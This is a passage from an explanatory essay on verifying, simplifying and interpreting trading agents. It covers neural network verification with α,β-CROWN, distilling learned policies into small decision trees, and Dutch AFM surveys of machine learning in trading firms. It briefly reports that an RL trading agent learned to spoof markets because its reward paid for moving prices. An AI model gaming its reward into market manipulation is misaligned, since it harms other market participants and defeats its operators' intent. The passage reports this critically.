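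Programs that verify networks have improved since then. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 edition of an annual competition for such programs (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It calculates upper and lower bounds on a network's output for a whole range of inputs. Suppose a firm wants to prove that an agent's orders stay below 500 shares at any price between $49.90 and $50.10. The first calculation might show only that orders are between 120 and 640 shares. The program then splits the price range in half and calculates bounds for each half. If they are 120 to 430 shares in one half and 210 to 480 in the other, the program has proved the limit for the whole range.

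Splitting takes more computation with each extra input, because the program may have to split along every input. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem, but the method also works for networks that control machines. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to use it to check the safety and stability of such networks directly. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) verifies networks that mark out a region in which a system can always stay safe. Its method can handle significantly larger networks than the kind of solver Bastani and colleagues used.

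A firm that only wants a proof therefore has less reason to use a tree than it did in 2018. But people can't read a verified network, so a tree is still better when a person has to understand the policy. With either kind of verification, proofs about profits or losses still require a model of the market.

### Is a tightly limited learner a costly way to write rules?

To train even a simple agent, a firm has to build a simulator, choose a reward, run the training and test the result. If the limits are tight, this work may produce a rule that a trader could have written in a few minutes. With a cap of 2 the rule is one line long, and with a cap of 3 it is the two-question tree. That tree would save $26.25 per order compared with the fixed schedule, whether an agent learned it or a programmer wrote it by hand. The programmer's version would also be easier to test and explain.

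In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) trained an agent on order-book data to bet on whether a price would rise or fall. The agent's state included the time, prices and trading volumes, and its policy was too complex to read. They then trained a simpler policy to imitate it, focusing mainly on the decisions that affected profit. The result was essentially one rule: bet on a rise if buyers want more at their best price than sellers offer at theirs, and on a fall otherwise.

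Traders already knew this rule. The AFM lists the balance between buyers and sellers in the order book among the common inputs to firms' models. The rule was profitable only because the simulation had no transaction costs. Even if it correctly predicts a price move of half a cent, it loses money when each trade costs one cent. A spoofer could also exploit the rule by placing a large false order to buy, which would make the agent bet on a rise.

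A defender of learning can reply that the agent still has to choose among its permitted actions, and that the right choice is rarely as obvious as in the example with two prices. Vyetrenko and Xu's agent has two actions in each of 48 situations, so it has 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion, possible policies. A trader could easily write one of them but would have trouble finding the best one. Once the agent has found a good policy, a person may be able to read it and see why it works.

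Computers can also find simple rules that people have missed. *dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that takes an exact model of a system, calculates the best policy and looks for a small tree that performs almost as well. The program ignores situations where the choice makes little difference, then checks that the tree's result is within a permitted distance ε of the best. The paper tests it on 38 problems, most with between 40,000 and 500,000 situations. With ε at 0.01, 30 problems needed a tree of at most 15 nodes, and 18 needed only a single node.

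For one problem, in which several processes compete for a shared resource, an earlier program had produced a tree with 171,373 nodes. Kinská and colleagues found that one node was enough, because nearly all of the choices in the larger tree made no difference. Nobody had noticed that such simple rules were almost optimal in these 18 problems. Their program calculates policies from a known model instead of learning them by trial and error, so this is better evidence that short rules can go unnoticed than it is evidence about trading agents.

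The two arguments are compatible if the firm uses learning to find the rule and then trades with the rule alone. The firm would have to compare the tree with the original agent under the same limits, in both calm and turbulent markets. If the agent saves $40 more per day than the tree but costs $100 more per day to monitor and retest, the firm should use the tree. The agent is worth keeping if the market changes so quickly that the tree would soon be out of date, or if no readable tree performs nearly as well.

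### Learned signals and simple trading rules

Many trading firms already use the compromise that Hall suggested, in which a learned model finds the signals and simpler rules trade on them. It was common among the high-frequency firms that the AFM surveyed in 2022. The AFM reported in 2023 that 80% to 100% of these firms' algorithms for trading shares and futures had a machine-learning component. The rules could be as simple as "if the model predicts a higher price in one second, send an order to buy". The available actions were to send, change or cancel an order.

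This arrangement makes some misconduct much less likely. Byrd's agent learned to spoof because it earned a reward when its orders moved the market in its favour. A model trained only to predict prices accurately gets no such reward, and if the trading rule isn't designed to place orders in order to cancel them, better predictions won't make it do so. The rule also limits the damage from a bad prediction. If it buys at most 3 lots per period, a model that is wrong every time can still lose money, but it cannot trigger an order for 300 lots.

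But a simple rule can be misleading. The models in the AFM's survey had hundreds or even thousands of inputs, and firms regularly updated the weights. A person could read that the algorithm buys when the model predicts a rise, but could not tell from the rule when it would buy. Although these algorithms had few actions, they were not fixed, and a person could not read them as a whole. The AFM also warned that they might be easy to manipulate. If the balance of the order book appears in ten different combinations of inputs, a firm may take longer to notice that somebody is distorting the balance with false orders.

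The AFM surveyed 323 firms in the first half of 2025 for a more recent report, *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026). Of the firms that used machine learning, 80% trained models on examples with known answers, as in price prediction, and 29% (13 firms) used reinforcement learning. The AFM describes this as consistent with its earlier findings, although the earlier survey found no reinforcement learning. The two surveys are hard to compare because the newer one covers many kinds of asset manager and all their uses of AI. The 13 firms do not necessarily let reinforcement learning choose orders.

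Firms that trade with their own money were among the most advanced users of AI. Of those that used AI or planned to within a year, 62% used it to predict prices and 65% to adjust the parameters of their trading algorithms. Adjusting parameters can change what an algorithm does while leaving every rule readable. For example, if a rule is "buy if the price is more than X cents below its average" and a model reduces X from 5 to 1 overnight, the algorithm could trade many times as often. The firm should therefore treat the new value as a change to the policy and put a fixed limit on how far the model can adjust X.
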